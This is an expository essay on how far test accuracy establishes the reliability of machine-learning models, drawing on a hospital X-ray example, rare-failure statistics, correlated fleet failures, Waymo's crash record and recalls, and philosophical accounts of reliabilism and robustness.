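A line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy in a new setting is useful to a hospital that has measured it for its own kind of model and its own kind of change. Suppose the hospital has tested twenty models on labelled films from a second hospital, and plotting each model's accuracy there against its held-out accuracy gives points close to a rising line. It can then estimate how a twenty-first model of the same sort would do there, and it has good reason to prefer the model with the highest held-out accuracy. The estimate is an average for films like those from the second hospital. Researchers have also proposed methods that estimate accuracy in a new setting without labels from it. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which provides 1,444 trained models for comparing such methods, notes that earlier work had not clearly established where they apply and where they stop working.

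Predicting accuracy from test results is riskier when nobody has tested the change in inputs, even if the change looks small. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. On a slightly changed track, the human champions easily outperformed it.

How reliably test accuracy predicts accuracy on anomalous inputs depends on the kind of anomaly. Corrupted inputs are the most favourable case, because researchers can produce them in bulk and check the prediction. But while CIFAR-10 models showed a close linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under fog, they did not under random pixel noise, so finding such a relationship for one kind of corruption does not guarantee a similar one for another.

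Test accuracy does not carry over to inputs from a class the model has no label for. Neither of the model's two labels fits a collapsed lung, so its accuracy on films showing one stays at zero even if its held-out accuracy improves from 95% to 99%. The hospital would need a model that can abstain.

A good average is even less help against an attacker. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple kind of network mathematically and found that two random versions with the same held-out error can be vulnerable to very different shifts in the inputs. A small shift designed against one version roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other. An attacker can study the particular model the hospital uses before choosing the shift, so it doesn't matter much that the shift would have little effect on most models.

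The plot also reveals little about how a model handles rare cases from the training distribution, such as a heart on the right side of the chest. The hospital's test may include one or two of them, and a second test set a few more, but each point on the plot is an average over thousands of films, so a model could get every one of these patients wrong and its point could still fall on the line.

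## Why rare failures hardly show in an average

Even a test set that matches next year's patients perfectly leaves the hospital with a problem, because accuracy is an average and rare inputs contribute very little to it. If a share p of all inputs are anomalies, then

total error = (1 − p) × error on normal inputs + p × error on anomalies

Say one film in 1,000 is an anomaly, and the hospital has to choose between two models. Model B is slightly better than model A on normal films but misreads nine anomalies out of ten. Suppose also misreading an anomaly does 100 times as much harm as misreading a normal film, perhaps because a patient with an unusual infection goes home untreated.

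| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on normal films | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Error on anomalies | 10% | 90% |
| Total error | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| Harm per 10,000 films (one normal error = 1) | 200 | 980 |

B scores better but does about five times as much damage. Anomalies are so rare here that getting all of them right, rather than all of them wrong, raises a model's score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a small improvement on normal films easily outweighs that gain. B would score better whenever fewer than about one film in 400 was an anomaly.

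The factor of 100 is invented, but B does more damage once an anomaly error is 2.5 times as harmful as a normal one. Anomaly errors could also be less harmful. If most of the anomalies were films so badly overexposed that the staff would notice and repeat them, B might be the right choice. To decide, the hospital needs some estimate of the harm, which accuracy doesn't include.

A test set of 10,000 films holds about ten anomalies, of which A misreads about one and B about nine. Those ten films would be enough to tell the two models apart if somebody had marked them as anomalies. Without the marks, B's eight extra errors are mixed in with 80 to 100 ordinary ones, and chance alone typically moves the total by about ten. Reporting accuracy separately for anomalies, or for the group of inputs with the lowest accuracy, would help, but ten films are too few for a precise estimate. A model that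 misreads 10% of anomalies has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model gets n independent inputs right without a single failure. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on f is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten anomalies without an error therefore show only that the error rate on anomalies is below about 30% (26% without the approximation). To lower the limit to 1%, the hospital would need 300 anomalies without an error, and would have to search about 300,000 films to find them.

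To show a failure rate of no more than one in a million over all films, the model must label 3 million in a row correctly, fifty times as many as it has ever labelled. If it makes one mistake along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million films.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

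That assumes the cars kill no one. If they kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, the same fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take around 500 years. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. More common outcomes are much easier to test. The fleet could show that it causes no more reported injuries than human drivers do by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

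Aircraft engineers have worked with even smaller numbers for decades. A frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is stricter than any one plane needs. But in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and that each plane has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating the required rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

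Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) reaches the same conclusion for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, which means more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

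Even when programmers fix the faults they find, the rare faults that remain can take too long to find by testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of removing bugs. If the improvement continued at that pace, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only with another long run without failures.

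### Starting from more than ignorance

It may seem unreasonable to judge a system only by its test record, as if its designers knew nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts out ignorant, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is

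t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a billion hours without a failure, there is thus an even chance of getting through another billion. Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

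A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, objects to Kalra and Paddock that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence before a car drives, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. This seems right, and it makes the required mileage less absolute. But the contributor also says that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. For a learned model, that earlier confidence usually comes largely from held-out accuracy, which has the weakness described above.

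Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their earlier argument and accept that faster computers allow far more simulated testing. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

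### Safety standards and learned models

Safety standards assign each function of a critical system a level based on how dangerous its failure would be. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, translates these levels into rough failure rates to show AI developers what they would have to achieve. He warns that this simplifies the standards, some of which state that software faults cannot be quantified at all. The table combines his rates with the rule of three.

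| Tolerable failure rate | Examples of levels | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Aviation D | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | Aviation C, general industry 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | Automotive A, general industry 2 | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | Automotive D, general industry 4 | 300 million | 34,200 years |
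| 1 in 1 billion hours | Aviation A | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Losing both of a car's rear lights falls under automotive level A, and an airbag going off by accident falls under level D.

The best image classifiers of 2020 gave the wrong answer on more than 10% of ImageNet photographs, and on more than 1% even when allowed five guesses. The general industrial standard sets limits per use for equipment that people use only occasionally, and an error rate above 1% meets only the lowest of its four levels. A system that continuously processes ten images per second handles 36,000 an hour, so even the lowest aviation level in the table allows it only one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of 99.999997%. Models have improved a great deal since 2020, but a model that misclassified one image in 10,000 would still make 3.6 errors an hour at this speed.

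The comparison is harsh in that a car doesn't crash every time its software misreads an image. The next image arrives a tenth of a second later, and other sensors may give a different reading. Lohn notes that the levels apply to whole functions, and that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. He also says one-in-a-million may be an unfair goal for classifying so many kinds of object, because the classifiers already outperformed people.

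Lohn's own experiment is more encouraging. He tested five standard networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs damaged in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the damage increased, though the shape of the decline depended on the network and the kind of damage. Many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Published results for a speech recognition system were similar, with error rates of 3–13% on clearly read text, 8–23% with various accents and 22–43% with background noise. People also did worse under the harder conditions, although they beat the system on nearly all of them.

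A gradual decline lets engineers test a system under harsher conditions than it will face in use. They can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually can't be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. Blur varies by degree, so a hospital could test its model on films blurrier than any it expects to see. But there is no comparable scale for a child with a pacemaker or a disease that the model has no label for.

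Lohn suggests that certifiers group inputs by their distance from the training distribution, estimate how often each group occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This splits the formula at the start into more than two terms. It would stop good performance on normal inputs from compensating for bad performance on anomalies, but someone still has to estimate the frequencies, including those of inputs nobody has seen.

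### Failures that strike together

The calculations above assume independent trials. A fleet of vehicles running the same software can violate this assumption badly.

Suppose a company has 4,000 identical cars, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about four cars fail each day, and more than ten rarely fail. If instead all the cars fail under the same condition, which occurs on one day in 1,000, all 4,000 fail on that day and none fail on the other 999. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a city can cope much more easily with four stalled cars a day than with 4,000 in one day.

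Testing is also far less informative in the shared case. If the company ran the whole fleet for a year, it would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures. With 1.46 million failure-free days of driving, it might apply the rule of three as if each were an independent trial and put the failure rate below about two in a million, a bound roughly 500 times too low. Because the condition affects the whole fleet at once, the company has only 365 trials, one for each day.

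Weaker dependence is costly too. If the outcomes for any two cars have a correlation of ρ, then a fleet of m cars estimates the average as precisely as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cars would. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 4,000 cars are worth 98 independent ones, and no fleet of any size is worth more than 100.

As Lohn points out, human drivers are less prone to failures across a whole fleet because they differ from one another. But when every car runs the same software, a company can test it in much more depth than it could test thousands of drivers, and can correct a known fault in every car at once.

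Engineers have tried to create diversity by having separate teams write the same program and combining their outputs by majority vote. Butler and Finelli work through an example with three versions, each of which fails on one run in a million. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same run. If they fail independently, the probability of this is 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion, so at one run per second the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If all three always failed on the same inputs, voting would not help, and the system would fail about once in 280 hours.

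John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers found the same in their own experiments. According to Littlewood and Strigini, using diverse versions improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. One reason they give, which applies directly to anomalies, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

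A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and each version fails on 70% of anomalies and never fails on anything else. Each version then has an overall failure rate of 0.07%. Even if their failures on any given anomaly are independent, two versions fail together on 0.049% of all inputs, which is 1,000 times the rate you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. Neural networks that differ only in their random seed probably also fail together more often than their averages imply, because all fifty of D'Amour's copies shared most of the fall in accuracy on pixelated photographs.

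Ordinary testing also cannot establish that the versions are independent. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Someone who concluded that the versions were independent would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

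### Waymo's averages and its recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their crash rates on the road. Unlike test accuracy, these rates cover whatever the cars actually met, so they don't depend on whether test data resembles the real world, but they are still averages over the whole deployment.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 58. Luck can't plausibly explain this difference, because if the human figure is right, even the upper end of a 95% interval around 3 crashes would be a reduction of about 85%. For crashes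 with any injury, the reduction is 82%.

The comparison has limits. The human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on roads mapped in advance. The count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, and none of these figures include cases where a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

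A rare event can affect a whole fleet. In December 2025, a power failure cut off nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and then updated the whole fleet with more information about power cuts.

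The company says the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, as one would expect of a fallback that can handle independent requests but not simultaneous ones. If 1,000 cars each need help for one minute in every 1,000, an average of one request is open at a time, and ten operators will almost never all be busy. If a blackout raises each car's need to one minute in ten, the same ten operators have an average of 100 open requests to handle.

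School buses have been a more persistent problem. In late 2025, Waymo issued a software update to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a recall query into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

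Waymo has issued two recalls over closed freeway lanes. The first, in June 2026, covered nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp closures into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At least eight similar incidents followed between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released an update on November 6 to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Wilkins also mentions that Waymo issued another recall because robotaxis had driven through dangerous flood water.

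California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited three that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and one that had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. In response, Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States.

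Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerns the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this on November 6.

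Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, the entire fleet, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871, but this may come from the June recall, since the figures are so close.

Waymo describes the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it expands to more complex driving environments. It says its data confirm that it is making roads safer, and that nobody reported collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. Both claims can be true even if the defect is serious. With eleven entries into closed lanes and no collisions, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 24% on the chance of a collision per entry.

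By a rough estimate, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would still be below that of human drivers even in that worst case. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, so at that pace they would have covered about 20 million miles in the five weeks with eight incidents. That is 0.4 closed-lane entries per million miles. If 24% of them led to a collision and every collision caused a serious injury, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would rise from about 0.01 to 0.11 per million miles. That is about ten times as high, but still about half the human benchmark of 0.21.

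## What it means for a model to be reliable

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate but have repeatedly entered closed lanes, so whether they count as reliable depends on the definition. The difference between definitions is easier to see with two models that the hospital might buy.

The letter model again uses the E on emergency films. In this example, it gets 98% of films right whatever the patient's age, but for the wrong reason. The adult model uses the shadow on the lung, as a radiologist would, but its developers trained it only on adults. It gets 95% of adults' films right and 70% of children's, so it is reliable only in a narrow domain.

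### Function, conditions and time

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. For example, a pump's reliability might be a 99% chance of delivering ten litres a minute for a year at temperatures between 0 and 40°C. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a similar definition from an international standard, in which reliability is an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions.

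Held-out accuracy is this kind of reliability for a single film. The function is to return the radiologist's label, and the condition is that the film comes from the training distribution. Reliability is much lower over a longer period. If errors are independent, a model with 97.2% accuracy has about a 6% chance (0.972¹⁰⁰) of labeling a hundred films without a mistake.

The definition works well for the adult model, which is fairly reliable if the stated conditions include only adults and unreliable if they include children. It is harder to apply to the letter model, which is 98% reliable as long as technicians keep printing the letter as they do now, because nobody would think to write that condition down. Engineers know that heat affects pumps, so they state a temperature range, but people often don't know which conditions matter for a learned model.

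### Robustness

Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, whose account Grote and colleagues summarise, define robustness as a relation in which a target stays stable when a modifier changes. A claim that a model is robust has to specify the target, the modifier, the range of changes and the tolerated loss. For example, a hospital could require that a model's accuracy (the target) fall by no more than two points (the tolerated loss) when the scanner (the modifier) is any of four listed types (the range). According to Grote and colleagues, the range should depend on which changes one can reasonably expect, and the tolerated loss on how serious errors would be.

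Robustness, unlike reliability, compares performance with a starting point. A model that gets 60% of films right on every scanner is perfectly robust to a change of scanner, but no hospital would call it reliable. A model that drops from 99.9% to 97% fails the two-point limit but may still be good enough if the hospital needs only 95%.

Under this definition, neither model is more robust overall. The letter model is robust to changes in the patient's age but not to changes in how technicians print the letter, and the reverse is true of the adult model.

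### Average and worst-case risk

Let ℓ be 1 when a model f gives the wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one. The average risk under a distribution P is the expected error:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

A held-out test estimates this quantity. The worst-case risk takes a whole set 𝒬 of distributions and looks only at the one where the model does worst:

R_𝒬(f) = max of R_Q(f) over all Q in 𝒬

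A model f is robust when R_𝒬(f) − R_P(f) ≤ α, where P is the starting point and α is the tolerated loss. The table gives the two models' error rates in three settings.

| | Adults, letter as now | Adults, letter at random | Children, letter as now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter model | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Adult model | 5% | 5% | 30% |

If 𝒬 contains the first two settings, the worst case is 50% for the letter model and 5% for the adult model, so the hospital should buy the adult model. If 𝒬 contains the first and third, the worst case is 2% for the letter model and 30% for the adult model, so the letter model is better. The hospital cannot determine mathematically which set to use.

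Someone who can assign probabilities to the settings doesn't need the worst case and can average the risk over them instead. This gives the average risk under one new distribution, a mixture of the old ones. For example, if the hospital treats only adults and there is a probability q that a software update will start printing the letter at random, the letter model's expected error is 2 + 48q percent. That is below the adult model's 5% as long as q is less than about 6%. The worst case is useful when people can list the possible changes but can't estimate their probabilities well. However, it counts a far-fetched setting as much as a likely one, so the hospital might accept three extra errors per hundred films to guard against an update that never happens.

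Rare anomalies barely affect a model's average error rate, but they can determine its worst-case risk. The error rate on any mixture of normal films and anomalies lies between the rates for the two groups, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the harder group. A model that misreads 90% of anomalies has a worst-case risk of 90%, even if only one film in a million is an anomaly. But the set 𝒬 cannot include every distribution. If it includes, for each film, a distribution that always produces that film, then a single misread film makes the worst-case risk 100%.

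### Reliability, safety and abstention

Reliability concerns whether a system does its job, and safety concerns whether it causes unacceptable harm. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses, had both kinds of fault. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) mentions that its makers had not tested the software well enough to catch the errors, and that the machine had no independent mechanism to keep a software failure from becoming a catastrophe. Better testing would have improved reliability by making failures rarer, and an independent cut-off could have improved safety by making the same failures much less harmful.

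A system can be reliable but unsafe. If a hospital model's only two labels are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", it meets its specification when it returns "no pneumonia" for a collapsed lung, but the patient may be sent home untreated. Some definitions of reliability for AI agents include safety, but defining the two separately makes it easier to see which one a given change improves.

A system that can abstain can meet a limit on wrong answers either by making fewer errors or by declining to answer when an error is likely. Suppose the hospital allows wrong diagnoses on at most 1% of films, and its model errs on 2%. If the model refers the 10% of films on which its confidence is lowest to a radiologist, and those films account for 60% of its errors, its wrong answers fall to 0.8% of all films. Abstention is also the only acceptable response to a film from a class that the model has no label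 for.

A model that refers every film to a radiologist never gives a wrong diagnosis, so it meets any limit on errors. It is also useless, since the radiologist still has to read every film. The requirement must therefore also set a minimum share of films that the model diagnoses correctly. Even for a model that always abstains, safety depends on the fallback. Referring a film is harmless if a radiologist reads it within minutes, but riskier if it waits overnight. A car that abstains in the middle of a freeway may cause a crash.

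### Reliabilism and the choice of cases

A doctor who accepts the model's diagnosis forms a belief, and philosophers have theories of when a belief is justified. The closest to the engineering definition is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman first formulated in 1979, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Wishful thinking and guesswork fail this test because they often lead to error, while perception and memory usually don't. If the process is accepting the model's diagnoses, its success rate is the model's accuracy. A doctor at the hospital is then justified in believing the letter model's diagnoses, however strange its method.

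Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that no process has just one success rate. In their example, Smith sees a maple tree through a window and believes that it is a maple. Only types of events have success rates, and the one-time events in Smith's eyes and brain belong to endlessly many types. For example, Smith formed a belief by sight, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). People are generally good at the first two and bad at the third. Goldman's theory cannot be applied to Smith's belief until someone specifies which type is relevant.

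The hospital faces the same problem when it chooses a test distribution. Suppose it receives a film of a ten-year-old with a pacemaker, and its model is right on 97% of all films, 93% of children's films and 88% of films with pacemakers. Each figure is a correct measure of the model's reliability on a class that includes this film. Narrowing the class eventually stops helping, because a class containing only this film has a success rate of either 0 or 100%, and the hospital can't find out which without knowing the right diagnosis.

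Conee and Feldman demand a general rule for picking the type of process. Choosing case by case, they argue, is like explaining horse races by saying that the winner was always "the suitable type" of horse. They look for a rule in common sense, science and context, find none, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Common-sense types are too broad, because a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

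This problem is more serious for Goldman than for the hospital, because Goldman needs a fact about which type determines whether a belief is justified. The hospital can decide which classes matter to it and require an acceptable success rate in each. The child with the pacemaker is then covered by both the requirement for children and the one for patients with pacemakers. As with the operational domain, the hospital has to list the classes before it sees the results.

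### Reliability near a single case

According to Grote and colleagues, Stefan Buijsman suggests that a process needs to be reliable only over a local range of inputs similar to the one at hand. The range must be large enough that the right answer is not an accident. In an example from the philosopher Jack Lyons, someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right. This method would count as perfectly reliable if the range contained only that problem.

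Local reliability suits models whose accuracy varies a lot between groups. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that one commercial program for classifying gender from photographs was right for 99.7% of lighter-skinned men but only 65.3% of darker-skinned women. A user could not judge from a single accuracy figure how far to trust its answer about a given person. Similarly, a doctor could justifiably trust the adult model for an adult but not for a child.

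Whether the letter model is locally reliable depends on the measure of similarity. It is reliable if the similar films are the ones the hospital normally receives, but not if they include the same film with the letter removed. The model may well be reliable on anomalous films like that of the child with a pacemaker, but the hospital can't measure this without labeled films of that kind.

### Answers that could easily have been wrong

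Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even a reliable model may not deserve trust. The main example is a real Covid-19 detector whose developers took X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from two different collections. The model learned to use differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It did very well in testing and might do reasonably well in practice, but it seems wrong for a hospital to rely on it.

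Vandenburgh explains this in terms of knowledge. Trusting a model means believing its answers without further checks, and many philosophers hold that one should believe only what one knows. Knowledge requires more than a true belief from a reliable source. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and you happen to look at it at 8:14, you form a true belief by a method that usually works, but you don't know the time. If you had looked a minute later, you would have been wrong. Many philosophers therefore add a safety condition. A belief is safe in this sense, which is unrelated to harm, if it could not easily have been false, or more exactly, if it is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person would still hold it.

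The letter model fails this condition even when it is right. Suppose it correctly diagnoses pneumonia in an emergency patient. The same patient could easily have come in with bronchitis, and the film would still have had an E on it, so the model would still have returned "pneumonia". Researchers tested the Covid-19 detector in a similar way, by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients' films, and the detector did worse on these images.

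Using an irrelevant feature makes a model's answer unsafe only if that feature can change the answer. Vandenburgh describes a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input y, which is also 0 or 1. The model computes z = x + 0.3xy and returns 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. An inspector who noticed that z depends on y might wrongly judge the model unsafe.

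A change in a model's surroundings can also make its correct answers unsafe. If a Covid-19 detector also flags every patient with SARS, a related disease, and there is one SARS patient for every 100 with Covid-19, about 1% of its positive answers are wrong for this reason. If there are 50 for every 100, a third are. Vandenburgh argues that in the second case all its Covid-19 diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS instead. Attacks likewise make answers unsafe only where they are likely enough, just as people can know they are looking at a zebra even though a zoo could have painted a mule to look like one.

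The step from trust to knowledge is the weakest. Doctors often treat a patient for probable pneumonia without knowing the patient has it, because waiting would be worse. For such decisions, they need a good estimate of the probability more than knowledge. The safety condition may also be closer to reliability than it seems. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if it is probable enough given the model's answer. A diagnosis is then safe when every way of being wrong is improbable among this hospital's patients, which is much like a low error rate over a well-chosen class. The condition is still useful because it leads testers to consider films that haven't turned up yet, such as a healthy lung with an E in the corner.

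### Durán's indicators

Durán stays with reliabilism but denies that accuracy alone establishes reliability. His computational reliabilism holds that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if it has a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which requires more than a good record so far. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán infers it from three types of indicator. The first is technical performance, including test accuracy, and the second is how well the system builds in expert and scientific knowledge. The third is social, and includes debate among scientists and attempts to replicate results.

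Durán applies this to a program by the computer scientists Wu and Zhang, who trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán reads this as an accuracy of about 95%, but AUC measures ranking. The program does well on the first type of indicator and badly on the second, because it uses no knowledge of what causes crime or how the law defines it. Durán concludes that its score does not justify believing that any particular person is a criminal. The letter model would fail for the same reason, since no medical theory connects a printed letter with pneumonia.

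Durán's example of reliability in a narrow domain is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States but adds that reporters found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. He concludes that a system may be reliable in one context and not in another. However, disagreement with doctors is weaker evidence than bad outcomes for patients, because treatment customs also differ between countries.

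Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. They criticize an earlier version, whose evidence for reliability includes a history of successful use and expert judgment. These are good evidence only if people in the field already have norms for how to use such models and when to trust them, and machine learning disrupts those norms. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's risk estimate. Durán's 2026 chapter regroups the indicators of reliability but still depends on experts and scientific communities.

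The reasoning is circular if the radiologists trust a model only because of its 97.2% accuracy, since their trust then adds nothing to that figure. But they have independent evidence if they have compared its diagnoses with laboratory tests or with how patients fared later. The circularity objection is strongest where no such check exists. For example, nobody can check a prediction that someone will commit a crime if released when the judge keeps that person in jail. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators against each other, so two hospitals could use his account and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

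### Hornischer's impossibility result

According to several of these accounts, a trustworthy answer should stay the same when the input changes slightly. Hornischer (2025) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that almost nothing counts as trustworthy under a strict version of this requirement.

His simplest theorem uses a fixed margin ε. A model gives an answer robustly on a film if it gives the same answer on every film less than ε away. The theorem assumes that whenever the model gives a trustworthy answer, it does so robustly. It also assumes that any realistic film can be gradually changed into any other, with every film along the way also realistic. Suppose "pneumonia" is a trustworthy answer, and that one film gets this answer and another doesn't. We can then connect the two by a chain of films s₀, s₁, …, s_N, each less than ε from the next.

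1. The model answers "pneumonia" on s₀. By assumption it does so robustly, so it gives the same answer on s₁.
2. Since it answers "pneumonia" on s₁, it does so robustly there too, and therefore also on s₂.
3. Repeating this step eventually gives "pneumonia" on s_N, which contradicts the choice of s_N.

If the path between the films has length 50 and ε is 0.1, dividing it into 501 equal steps makes each step shorter than ε. For an answer to be trustworthy, the model must therefore give it on every film or on none, and a program that always answers "pneumonia" meets this condition.

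The chain breaks if the pneumonia films and the healthy films form two clusters with a gap of at least ε between them. Hornischer accepts that some tasks are like this, but in many others the classes run into each other, as mild pneumonia shades into a healthy lung. His main theorem needs neither a distance nor a connected space. It rests on four principles about a model's behaviour, such as answering "pneumonia":

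- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows it on that input.
- Robustness: wherever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if the model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly doesn't show it.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the behaviour of never being on the verge of it. On each input, the model then either shows the original behaviour or robustly doesn't.

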